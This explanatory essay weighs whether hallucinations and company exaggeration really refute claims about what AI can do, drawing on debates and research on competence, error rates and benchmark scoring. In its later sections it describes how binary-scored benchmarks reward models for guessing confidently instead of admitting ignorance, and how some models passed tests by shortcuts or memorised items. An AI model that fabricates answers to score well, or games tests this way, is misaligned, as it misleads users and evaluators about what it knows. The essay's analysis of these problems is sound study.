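# Hallucination, Company Exaggeration and the Evidence for What AI Systems Can Do

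## The two arguments and the claims they are aimed at

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They produce essays, computer code and legal prose on request, and some of what they produce is false but stated as confidently as the rest. The companies that sell them also have a record of promising more than they deliver. People often cite these two facts as reasons to reject claims about what AI can do. Few dispute the facts themselves, but there is disagreement over what follows from them.

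Suppose a student asks a chatbot for five articles on the Corn Laws and finds that two of them do not exist. She concludes that the chatbot can't do research. We can call her reasoning, "it makes things up, so it cannot really do this", the hallucination argument. Her brother reads an interview in which the head of an AI company predicts that its next model will do a junior accountant's job. He dismisses the prediction because the man has subscriptions to sell. We can call his reasoning, "the company profits from saying so, so it is not true", the self-interest argument.

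Both arguments have a large public following. *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), by the science writer Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer, quotes a social media post with more than 70,000 likes that said ChatGPT "doesn't 'know' things. It autocompletes sentences. It makes things up." *Nothing To See Here*, from restructurednews, discusses a post in which the computer scientist David William Silva combined the two arguments. He called AI "pattern-matching with a confidence problem" and said the public has fallen for what is mostly a way to raise money.

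Both arguments are missing a premise. Getting from "it makes things up" to "it cannot do this" requires assuming that a system which sometimes invents things cannot do the task at all, which is too strong for most tasks. The self-interest argument requires assuming that a claim is false whenever the speaker gains by it, but a firm whose product works also gains by saying so. Weaker premises may still be enough, depending on the task and on exactly what someone has claimed.

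### Some terms

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that a model at this stage is nothing like today's ChatGPT, because on the internet the text after a question is usually not the answer. Further training steers the model towards responses that people prefer and, in newer models, towards working through a problem in steps before answering. None of this guarantees that the model's fluent sentences are true. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though some writers prefer the word "confabulation".

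*Capability* means what a system can do under suitable conditions, and *reliability* means how often it succeeds over repeated attempts under stated conditions. A model might get a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer in one line, but right when it may write out the working or call a calculator. *Elicitation* means the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. The student with the missing articles ran one trial of one chatbot, perhaps with no access to a library catalogue. She learned something about that setup, but she hasn't tested whether the same model would invent articles if it could search a catalogue.

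### Four claims about a legal brief

A brief is the document in which a lawyer sets out a client's argument and cites earlier court decisions in support. Someone who says "AI can write legal briefs now" may mean any of these:

- A language model can produce a brief that a competent lawyer would sign.
- It does so nine times out of ten.
- It can do a lawyer's work.
- A law firm that uses it comes out ahead.

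The claim that a model can write a good legal brief is an *existence claim*, so one good brief is enough to establish it, provided that a competent lawyer has looked up every case in the brief and that no person wrote the hard parts. Once there is such a brief, no number of bad ones refutes the claim.

"Nine times out of ten" is a *rate claim*, and testing it takes many briefs on a fair sample of cases. In the most familiar story about AI and briefs, the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who was suing an airline for a client, filed a brief in 2023 with precedents he had got from ChatGPT. According to Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025), the airline's lawyers could not find some of the cases, the judge asked to see them, and Schwartz sent excerpts instead of the customary full opinions. The court fined him and his co-counsel. The episode shows that the ChatGPT of 2023 could invent precedents and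 that a practising lawyer could fail to notice, but it is little help in estimating the rate. Newspapers don't report on briefs whose citations are in order, which makes the tool look worse than it is. They also don't report invented cases that nobody looks up, which makes it look better.

Besides drafting briefs, lawyers interview clients, judge whether a witness will hold up under questioning, negotiate, advise on whether to settle, and answer to a court for what they file. A model could draft excellent briefs every time, and the claim that it can do a lawyer's whole job could still be false.

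Whether the tool is worth using depends partly on the time it saves and the damage its errors do. In an invented example, a brief takes ten hours by hand, and checking and repairing a model's draft takes four. If *p* is the chance that a fabricated case survives the check, and the resulting damage (the fine, the refund, the lost client) is equivalent to 200 hours of work, the average saving per brief is 10 − 4 − 200*p* hours. At *p* = 1% the firm saves four hours a brief, at 3% it breaks even, and at 5% it loses four. Software that links every citation to the actual decision would cut both the checking time and *p*, and might turn a loss into a gain without any change to the model. Even a model that gets only three drafts in ten right can be worth using if a bad draft takes a minute to spot.

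So a single law office could correctly answer "yes" to the existence claim, "often, but not often enough to skip the check" to the rate claim, "no" to the claim about the whole job, and "only if we check" to the question of money.

The hallucination argument looks weak as an objection to existence claims but considerably stronger against the other three. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and probably the most quoted critic of language models, uses it in the stronger way. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he dismisses the fear that generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including language models) will eliminate office jobs: "There are too many white-collar jobs where getting the right answer actually matters." His argument is about reliability across whole occupations, and it is compatible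 with a model often getting the right answer.

The self-interest argument applies to any of the four claims when the company's word is the main evidence, and it weakens as other evidence comes in. How far to discount an interested witness is a separate question. The argument is most useful as a set of questions, which a buyer can ask without deciding that the vendor is lying. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan brief for public bodies, tells them to ask what a vendor claims, how convincing the vendor's evidence is, whether independent evaluations exist, how much labour human oversight will take, and what benefits would offset the cost. It also warns that many company claims about present products are really claims about future ones.

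### What the sceptics hold

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton started a public quarrel with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay in his newsletter, Platformer. He sorted AI's critics into two camps. One, mostly outside the industry, holds that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, which includes many people who build or study the systems, holds that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton counted himself in that one. By his account, the first camp argues that language models predict text and do not understand concepts, so they cannot become superintelligent. It also argues that making them bigger brings diminishing returns and that these limits are permanent, so the investment will never pay off.

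Newton complained that people who reason this way are "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while engineers raise the ceiling. Marcus had once published prompts that exposed GPT-2's bad arithmetic and GPT-3's bad everyday reasoning, and Newton wrote that GPT-4 got them all right. For positive evidence, he pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time and the industry's plan to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure the following year. He also gave examples of AI in use, including an Australian bank that reported halving its customers' losses to scams and a system that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

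None of these three kinds of evidence measures how often the systems answer correctly. The user numbers are good evidence that people find the product worth opening, and the spending plans are evidence of what investors expect. The list supports claims that systems with particular abilities exist, though the bank's example rests on the bank's own word. The next day, Marcus argued in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that some of the systems on the list are probably special-purpose programs with little or no generative AI. If he is right about the tuberculosis detector, its success is not evidence of what ChatGPT can do. Bender (2026) notes more generally that the term "artificial intelligence" covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, and still has no precise definition.

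Marcus also denied holding the view Newton attributed to him. "Of course AI is real," he wrote. He thinks that language models are "wildly overrated" and already dangerous, and that human-level AI will come, though not soon and not from scaling up language models alone. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he accepted that generative AI helps with coding and brainstorming. The question for him was "whether the constantly-extolled benefits outweigh the costs", which is a larger-scale version of the claim about paying.

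Marcus's technical objection was about those old prompts. Once a critic publishes a failure, the example probably ends up in the next model's training data, so a correct answer to it doesn't prove that the underlying kind of error has gone. This is a fair objection to Newton's use of GPT-4. But the original failures are also weak evidence, because Marcus chose them for being failures, and hand-picked errors are no better a guide to a model's error rate than hand-picked successes. His December 2024 verdict that progress had slowed also concerned models that their makers have since replaced several times.

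The clearest version of the self-interest argument in the exchange is in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, by Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University. "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured," he wrote. He conceded that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 and that the industry had been very good at hitting its benchmark goals. But he did not believe the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that its technology would "solve all of physics". Karpf argued that Altman "has a product to sell" and that such predictions are meant to bring in money, which nobody gives back if the predictions fail.

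Karpf's cautionary case was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that police departments bought to locate gunfire. Reporters at first believed the marketing and worried about privacy. But Karpf says the error rate was always too high for the police to rely on the system, and an audit in New York later found that it wasted officers' time. He thinks generative AI works better than ShotSpotter but that its promoters have far greater ambitions, in medicine, law, education and defence. He argues that saying a product "cannot actually replace your radiologist, your lawyer" is very different from calling it fake. In terms of the legal brief, Karpf is disputing the claim about the whole job but not the existence claim.

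Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, go further than either. In their book they call AI "a con" and the name "a marketing term" for a jumble of unrelated kinds of automation. Yet they also write that some applications of machine learning are well tested and deserve their place, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine more closely. In most of their cases, they object that someone oversells a system, people use it as advertised, and somebody gets hurt. They have an additional objection to using AI for legal representation, tutoring or diagnosis. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype* summarises it as the view that such work depends on the thought behind the words and the relationships it sustains, while a text generator supplies only the words.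 That seems right about much tutoring, but it is harder to see why a judge with a sound, fully checked brief should mind how it was first drafted.

Few of the other critics hold that AI does nothing. Willison (2024) reports that the educator Benjamin Riley answered Newton by dividing the sceptics into at least nine groups. The technology writer Brian Merchant, in a conversation that the Carnegie Endowment published, said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and saw little controversy over whether it can write code. Critics have a tactical reason not to call AI useless. According to a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, those who do so lose credibility with everyone whose own experience contradicts the claim.

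Kagan-Kans thinks this kind of care gets lost on the way to the public. His February 2026 essay quotes four left-leaning magazines that treat "it only predicts the next word" as settling the question. He compares this to the old argument that carbon dioxide is too small a part of the air to warm the planet, since both use a description of a mechanism, which may even be accurate, in place of a measurement of its effects. He grants that the suspicion has causes. The technology industry had just spent years promoting cryptocurrency, and its executives keep building a product they say might destroy the world. But he disputes that distrusting the executives justifies dismissing the technology when, by his figures, AI companies' revenues are growing five- to tenfold a year.

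He also finds it incoherent for critics to say both that AI cannot do people's jobs and that bosses will use it to replace them. But the critics can answer that an employer can save money with a tool that does the work badly if customers bear the consequences. AI can therefore be worth paying for, from the employer's point of view, even if it cannot do the whole job.

*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply to Kagan-Kans, argues that much of the left's criticism has always concerned what managers do to workers with AI, the energy that data centres use, and the use of people's work in training without their consent, rather than capability. Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, likewise rejects the label of "denialism" and describes AI's opponents as people who refuse the boosters' premises. Neither answer contradicts any existence claim. One sceptical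 position, Bender's, does appear to. Kagan-Kans quotes her as writing that a model which trains only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. This is a thesis about what meaning is, so no test score could overturn it, and it does not predict whether the next brief will cite real cases.

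## What a failure can show about an ability

The student who found two invented articles in her chatbot's list concluded that it can't do research. Most of us are slower to judge a person that way. A well-prepared candidate can fail an exam from nerves, and someone who gets lost halfway through a long sentence still knows English grammar. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave this distinction its standard terms, *competence* for a speaker's knowledge of a language and *performance* for what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes his view that people speak by following grammatical rules they aren't conscious of. A slip of the tongue is therefore poor evidence that the speaker lacks the rule.

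The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. He defined competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance as observable behaviour. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) start from these definitions in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Since some readers will object that a machine doesn't know anything, they offer a version that doesn't mention knowledge. In that version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, which makes competence nearly the same as capability.

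A student can perform well without competence, by cheating for example, or perform badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount successes rather than failures.

### Three ways to fail at something a model can do

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail. One is an *auxiliary task demand*, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The clearest experiment on this is by Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so a researcher can test whether it tracks English grammar by comparing the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every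 child have studied", or by asking it which sentence is better. Hu and Levy did both with six models of the time, and the probabilities were generally at least as accurate as the models' answers. To answer the question, a model has to report the difference between the sentences as well as detect it. Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers to such questions are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical pattern.

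An unequal test can also make a model seem less able than it is. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty". But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people were tested on.

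The best-known failure of this sort is miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The paper compares the mistake to a limit of eyesight rather than of reasoning.

A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the researcher chooses before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it fills the blank in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favours "jars", which is wrong, but after more repetitions the same model favours "glow sticks"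 for the same sentence. Commercial reasoning models get extra computation by writing out intermediate steps, and Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that allowing more of these steps raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Anyone who claims that a model can't solve a problem therefore needs to state how much computation it had.

The third obstacle is *interference* between mechanisms inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and later formed a general method. For a while both operated at once, and the memorised answers caused errors on new sums until further training removed them. So a network can contain a working method for a task and still get the task wrong. However, these networks were small enough for researchers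 to analyse their mechanisms. If a commercial chatbot invents a court case, interference is only a guess at the cause until somebody finds the mechanism.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

If failures don't refute an ability, we need another way to decide whether a model has it. A natural definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think most researchers use something like this definition, but argue that it is too broad. In their example, a man called Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. If Kevin has memorised the labels for all these vases, his record is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Similarly, if a user instructs a chatbot to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct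 answer is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if there are some background conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling its output) under which it reliably succeeds across a range of X-type questions when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. In their shorthand, the model would reliably succeed if it "tried", though they don't mean that it has a will. They suggest testing for "trying" by altering the question. The answer should change when something relevant changes, such as 24 in place of 23, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The chatbot instructed to say "57" fails the first part of this test. For a legal brief, the cited cases should change with the point of law, not with how politely the lawyer asks.

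Refusals don't count as failures on this account. Companies train their models to decline some requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries rather than what it would do if it tried.

The account also limits what a single success can establish. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including an excellent brief, but it would be absurd to say that it can write briefs. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is likewise weak evidence of an ability, because it could easily be luck, but one sound twenty-page brief is strong evidence, provided the model didn't copy it, because the chance of producing it by luck is negligible.

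The word "reliably" is imprecise, since Harding and Sharadin give no number and allow the threshold to vary with what is at stake. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this by setting two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a given problem. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible. Above the upper one, the model solves the problem dependably, which rules out lucky guesses. Between the two, the model sometimes succeeds, and much of the public argument about what AI "can" do concerns tasks in this range. People answer yes or no depending on whether they have seen a success or a failure, but a success rate would be more informative.

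### How many failures it takes

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding in all of ten independent tries is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its chance of failing at least once is about 97%. A system that never succeeds is certain to fail at least once. If someone tries the task ten times with a chatbot and posts a screenshot of a failure, the screenshot is almost no evidence of which of the two systems she was using. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, where a ratio of exactly 1 would mean no evidence either way.

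A failure on a single try that she announced beforehand is stronger evidence. The hopeless system is certain to fail, and the system that succeeds 70% of the time fails with probability 0.3, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.3. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now be about 77% confident that the system is hopeless. Someone who has already seen the system succeed should hardly change their mind, because a hopeless system never succeeds.

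The 70% system would fail all ten of ten tries with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. A system that never succeeds would certainly fail all ten, so that result is roughly 170,000 times as likely under "never" as under the 70% rate. If one of the ten tries had succeeded, "never" would be false, but the 70% rate would still be hard to believe, since a system with that rate has at most one success in only about 1 in 7,000 sets of ten.

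A run of failures also sets an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred straight failures put the rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. For ten tries the exact bound is 26%, so ten straight failures nearly rule out a 70% rate but are compatible with a system that works one time in five. The bound never reaches zero, and even a 1% success rate can be valuable if a checker can pick a good answer out of several hundred.

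All this assumes the tries are independent, and they often aren't. Asking about "strawberry" ten times gives ten failures with one cause, which are little more evidence than a single failure. Ten different questions in the same bad format also share an obstacle. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky random draw or software that misread the answer. The paper recommends looking for weakness across groups of similar items.

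The result also depends on what counts as one try. The student has one failure in one try if she counts lists, but three successes in five if she counts articles. By the second count, the chatbot can evidently name real articles on the Corn Laws, though it gets too many wrong to be a good source for a bibliography. Both counts give her reason to check the list, but neither supports her conclusion that the chatbot can't do research.

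### Why an invented source might be worse than a wrong answer

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still argue that a fabrication is a revealing kind of failure. A wrong sum might be a slip, but an invented court case with a plausible name, volume and page number suggests that the model was producing text that looked like a citation. If so, it may have been doing the same thing when its citations were real.

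Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give an account of why models invent legal citations in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that lawyers' briefs don't contain the sentence "I don't actually know the relevant case law", so training on text reinforces confident citations more strongly than admissions of ignorance. When a model doesn't know a precedent, inventing one is the closest it can get to what a lawyer would have written. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which internal mechanism this training produces.

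Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the inference with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests and then scores no better than chance on tests that other instructors set. The tutor has to reconsider the earlier marks, because she may have cheated or he may have kept reusing questions. This has happened with language models. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who studied BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It had largely relied on shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words, and its scores fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a public collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

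I think this is the sceptic's best argument, but its strength depends on what the earlier successes were. If they were all citations of famous cases, a few fabrications on obscure points should make us doubt that the model can find precedents in general. Fabrications can't cancel the evidence from a success that memory or a lucky guess could not have produced, such as a correct solution to a new problem. Researchers can also test the hypothesis that true and invented citations come from the same process. If it is right, accuracy should fall steeply as cases get rarer in the training text.

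Fabrication and real recall can also exist in one system. In a standard psychology experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later report with confidence that the list included "sleep", which it didn't. Nobody concludes from this that people have no memory. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with some hallucinations. The parallel shows that one made-up answer isn't enough evidence that a language model makes up all its answers, though it doesn't prove that language models have anything like memory.

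### Whether the distinction can excuse anything

A sceptic may also suspect that no test can disprove a claim that a model is competent, because the model's defenders credit its successes to ability and blame its failures on the conditions.

A dispute over analogies shows that the worry is reasonable. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, because their scores dropped when the alphabet was shuffled into an unfamiliar order. Webb and colleagues (2024) answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which is a separate skill and one that language models perform badly without a tool such as a programming language. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this answer, but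 they concede that people also have to count to solve the shuffled puzzles and are merely less hindered by it. Every test requires something besides the ability in question, so a determined defender can always blame a failure on something else.

A good excuse for a failure can be tested. If the proposed obstacle really caused the failure, removing it should restore the performance. Hu and Levy removed the need to answer a question about grammar, Lampinen removed the difference in preparation, and Geiping and colleagues removed the limit on computation. In the analogy dispute, the corresponding experiment is to give the model a program for counting but have it work out the analogy itself. If it still fails, Webb and colleagues' explanation is wrong, and anyone who then proposes a new obstacle needs a new experiment to test it.

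The help must not supply the answer, because a prompt that contains the solution will raise any model's score. Harding and Sharadin's test guards against this, since a model that is repeating its prompt will give the same answer when the question changes.

Their account also separates a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. Kevin, with his memorised labels, could do the job for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. Conversely, a lawyer whose chatbot has no law library to search is right to judge the chatbot she has, as long as she doesn't extend the verdict to the same model with better tools.

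### Indifference to the truth

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's falsehoods should be called "bullshit" rather than "hallucination". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In his sense, a bullshitter, such as a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and if it has something like intentions, these come from its design, which aims at text that would pass for a person's. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to truth, even when its statements are correct. They reject "hallucination" because the word suggests a fault in a system that normally perceives the world, and they think ChatGPT has no such system.

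Even if the three philosophers are right about all of this, it doesn't follow that the statements are usually false, and they don't claim that it does. They accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, partly because true sentences are often likely ones. A pocket calculator is also indifferent to truth, but we trust it because its makers designed it to give correct answers and people have checked that it does.

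The useful question is how strongly a model's training selects for correct answers. The Glasgow account mainly emphasises the imitation of human text, which was fair for the ChatGPT of 2023. Developers of reasoning models have since added a training stage that rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check them, as Millière and Rathkopf describe. In those fields, training favours correct answers whether or not the model cares about being right. There may be no such check for a remark about a minor historian, so the Glasgow argument applies more strongly there. The Glasgow philosophers also doubted that connecting chatbots to search engines and databases would solve the problem, which can be tested by measuring error rates.

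The argument does apply to testimony. When a careful colleague mentions an article, that is some reason to believe it exists, because she would have kept quiet if she weren't sure. If a chatbot would have produced a title either way, its confidence is no evidence that the article exists, and the reader can rely only on the system's track record and the library catalogue.

### Failures that would count against an ability

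A hypothetical trial might test whether a model can find legal precedents. The tester draws 200 points of law, some common and some obscure, at random from real disputes. She gives the model a searchable database of decisions, ample computing time and a few worked examples. She asks each question in two wordings, sets refusals aside and has a lawyer look up every case the model cites.

If the model finds a relevant decision for none of the 200 questions, its success rate on such questions is probably below 1.5%, and no obvious obstacle remains to explain the failure. If it succeeds on the famous points but invents cases for the obscure ones even with the database open, it was probably reciting from memory earlier. If its citations change when only the wording changes, or stay the same when the point of law changes, it isn't responding to the legal question. Any of these results would be good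 evidence that this model lacks the ability. If it finds the right decision 70% of the time and invents one the rest of the time, it has the ability, but a lawyer would still need to check its work before filing it.

### When small errors add up

That last model would be more likely to fail if a brief needed twenty citations. If each step of a task has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, a hundred steps succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A thousand steps succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. People often argue from this that systems that hallucinate will never manage long projects, however good they look on short ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make the milder point that building a moon rocket takes long chains of thinking with a very low error rate.

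The formula is correct, but it assumes that nobody notices errors. Human programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish large programs, because they find many of the mistakes when the program crashes, a test fails or a colleague objects, and then fix them. If nine in ten errors are caught and fixed, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

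Review can also introduce errors. If the reviewer changes 1% of the correct steps to wrong ones, the effective error rate rises back to about 1.1%, and the chance of success is 33%, slightly worse than with no review. A model checking its own work may well do this, especially with hallucinations, since an invented case looks as plausible on a second reading as it did on the first. A compiler, a test suite or a database of court decisions is a better check, because it doesn't miss errors for the same reasons the model does. Compounding should therefore limit long tasks most severely in fields where mistakes show up late or not at all. Outside bodies directly measure how long a task current models can complete.

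By the same formula, success on long tasks is very sensitive to improvements in the error rate. The number of steps that a system can complete half the time is roughly 0.69/*e*, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. A user would hardly notice the difference between those two systems on short tasks.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what hallucination implies for the future. On If Anyone Builds It, they agree that hallucinations limited what the models of mid-2025 could do, but they say that this "cuts both ways". Unreliability might hold AI back for years, or it might be the last obstacle, so that systems cross some critical threshold soon after someone fixes it. They don't claim to know which. A fix would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, so one may come soon. But the problem may also be unusually hard to solve, since several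 years of such effort haven't solved it.

Their argument about the danger of AI assumes only that someone will eventually build more reliable systems, whether by adjusting language models or by replacing them. The hallucinations of 2025 are not evidence for or against that assumption. A reader who doubts it will want to see that error rates have fallen.

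## How often models make things up, and whether it tracks ability

Since 2023, hallucination has become much rarer on some tasks but is still common enough on others to ruin the work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this unevenness with a theory of why models guess. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, but the core of the theory is a proof that others can check.

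"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different wrong dates, none of them even in the right season.

### Why a model guesses

The proof concerns a *base model*, a language model that has completed only its first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a body of text. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that every statement in that text is true. They then compare producing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can be used to sort statements by accepting those with high probability and rejecting the rest. If it sorts badly, it must also produce falsehoods.

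To make this exact, let V be the set of true statements of some kind, say about birthdays, and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the sorter's test consists of true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half consists of falsehoods chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

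rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorter's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures the model's *miscalibration*, or how far its probabilities depart from the real frequencies. It is usually small after the first stage of training. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates most likely, a simple rescaling would improve its training score, so training tends to correct the error.

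An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the sorter wrongly accepts a tenth of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects a tenth of the truths, so it is wrong 10% of the time. Each of the |E|/10 accepted falsehoods has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce them more than a tenth of the time. A calibrated model also gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the training text, which is a tenth. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and falsehoods account for the rest. In total, the model produces falsehoods about 20% of the time, twice the sorter's error rate. For birthdays |V|/|E| hardly matters, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

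Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday isn't in the training data, no model, however large, can work it out from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will be asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training text. They use a method from Alan Turing that estimates the share of unseen things from the things seen only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A base model will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may still be right about the people whose birthday appeared once, since they are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

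This fits what users see. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in thousands of places, but they do much worse on a minor academic's. It also fits the experience of the Corn Laws student from the first section, if the two articles the model made up for her were on points where the real literature is obscure.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, though some writers conclude otherwise. Their example is a program that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text poorly, and the theorem applies only to models that imitate it well. Later training can move a model away from imitation, so the proof sets no lower limit on the error rate of a finished product.

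Some errors have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, a mistake like miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted correctly.

The strongest models may also have stored more facts than they can readily recall. Search Engine Journal's *Google: Subject/Object Entity Order Affects AI Answers* describes a study in which Google researchers separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They estimated that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason first, the failures fell to 11–12%. Recall also depended on the order in which names appeared in the text a model had read. A model that had read "Oasis played their first gig at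 the Boardwalk club" had more trouble naming the band when given the club than the other way round, though it could pick out the band from a list.

Recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, for people as well as models, so "stored" is a fairly weak sense of "known". But if the Google researchers are right, many factual errors in recent models occur because the model fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, and some of these errors disappear when it gets more time. The researchers found that the recall gap is wider for rare facts, so we should still expect more errors on those, whether or not they are right about the cause.

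### Why later training doesn't stop it

Companies put their base models through further training partly to reduce hallucination, yet models still make things up when they could say they don't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", but its scale could still rank that response below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

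Suppose two models can each correctly answer 50 questions out of 100. The first responds "I don't know" to the rest and scores 50. The second guesses on the rest, gets four right, and scores 54 with 46 false answers. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the second model higher, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings will prefer it.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring and to tell the model about the change. The instructions would name a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

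*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs 9. At *t* = 0.75 it costs 3. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.)

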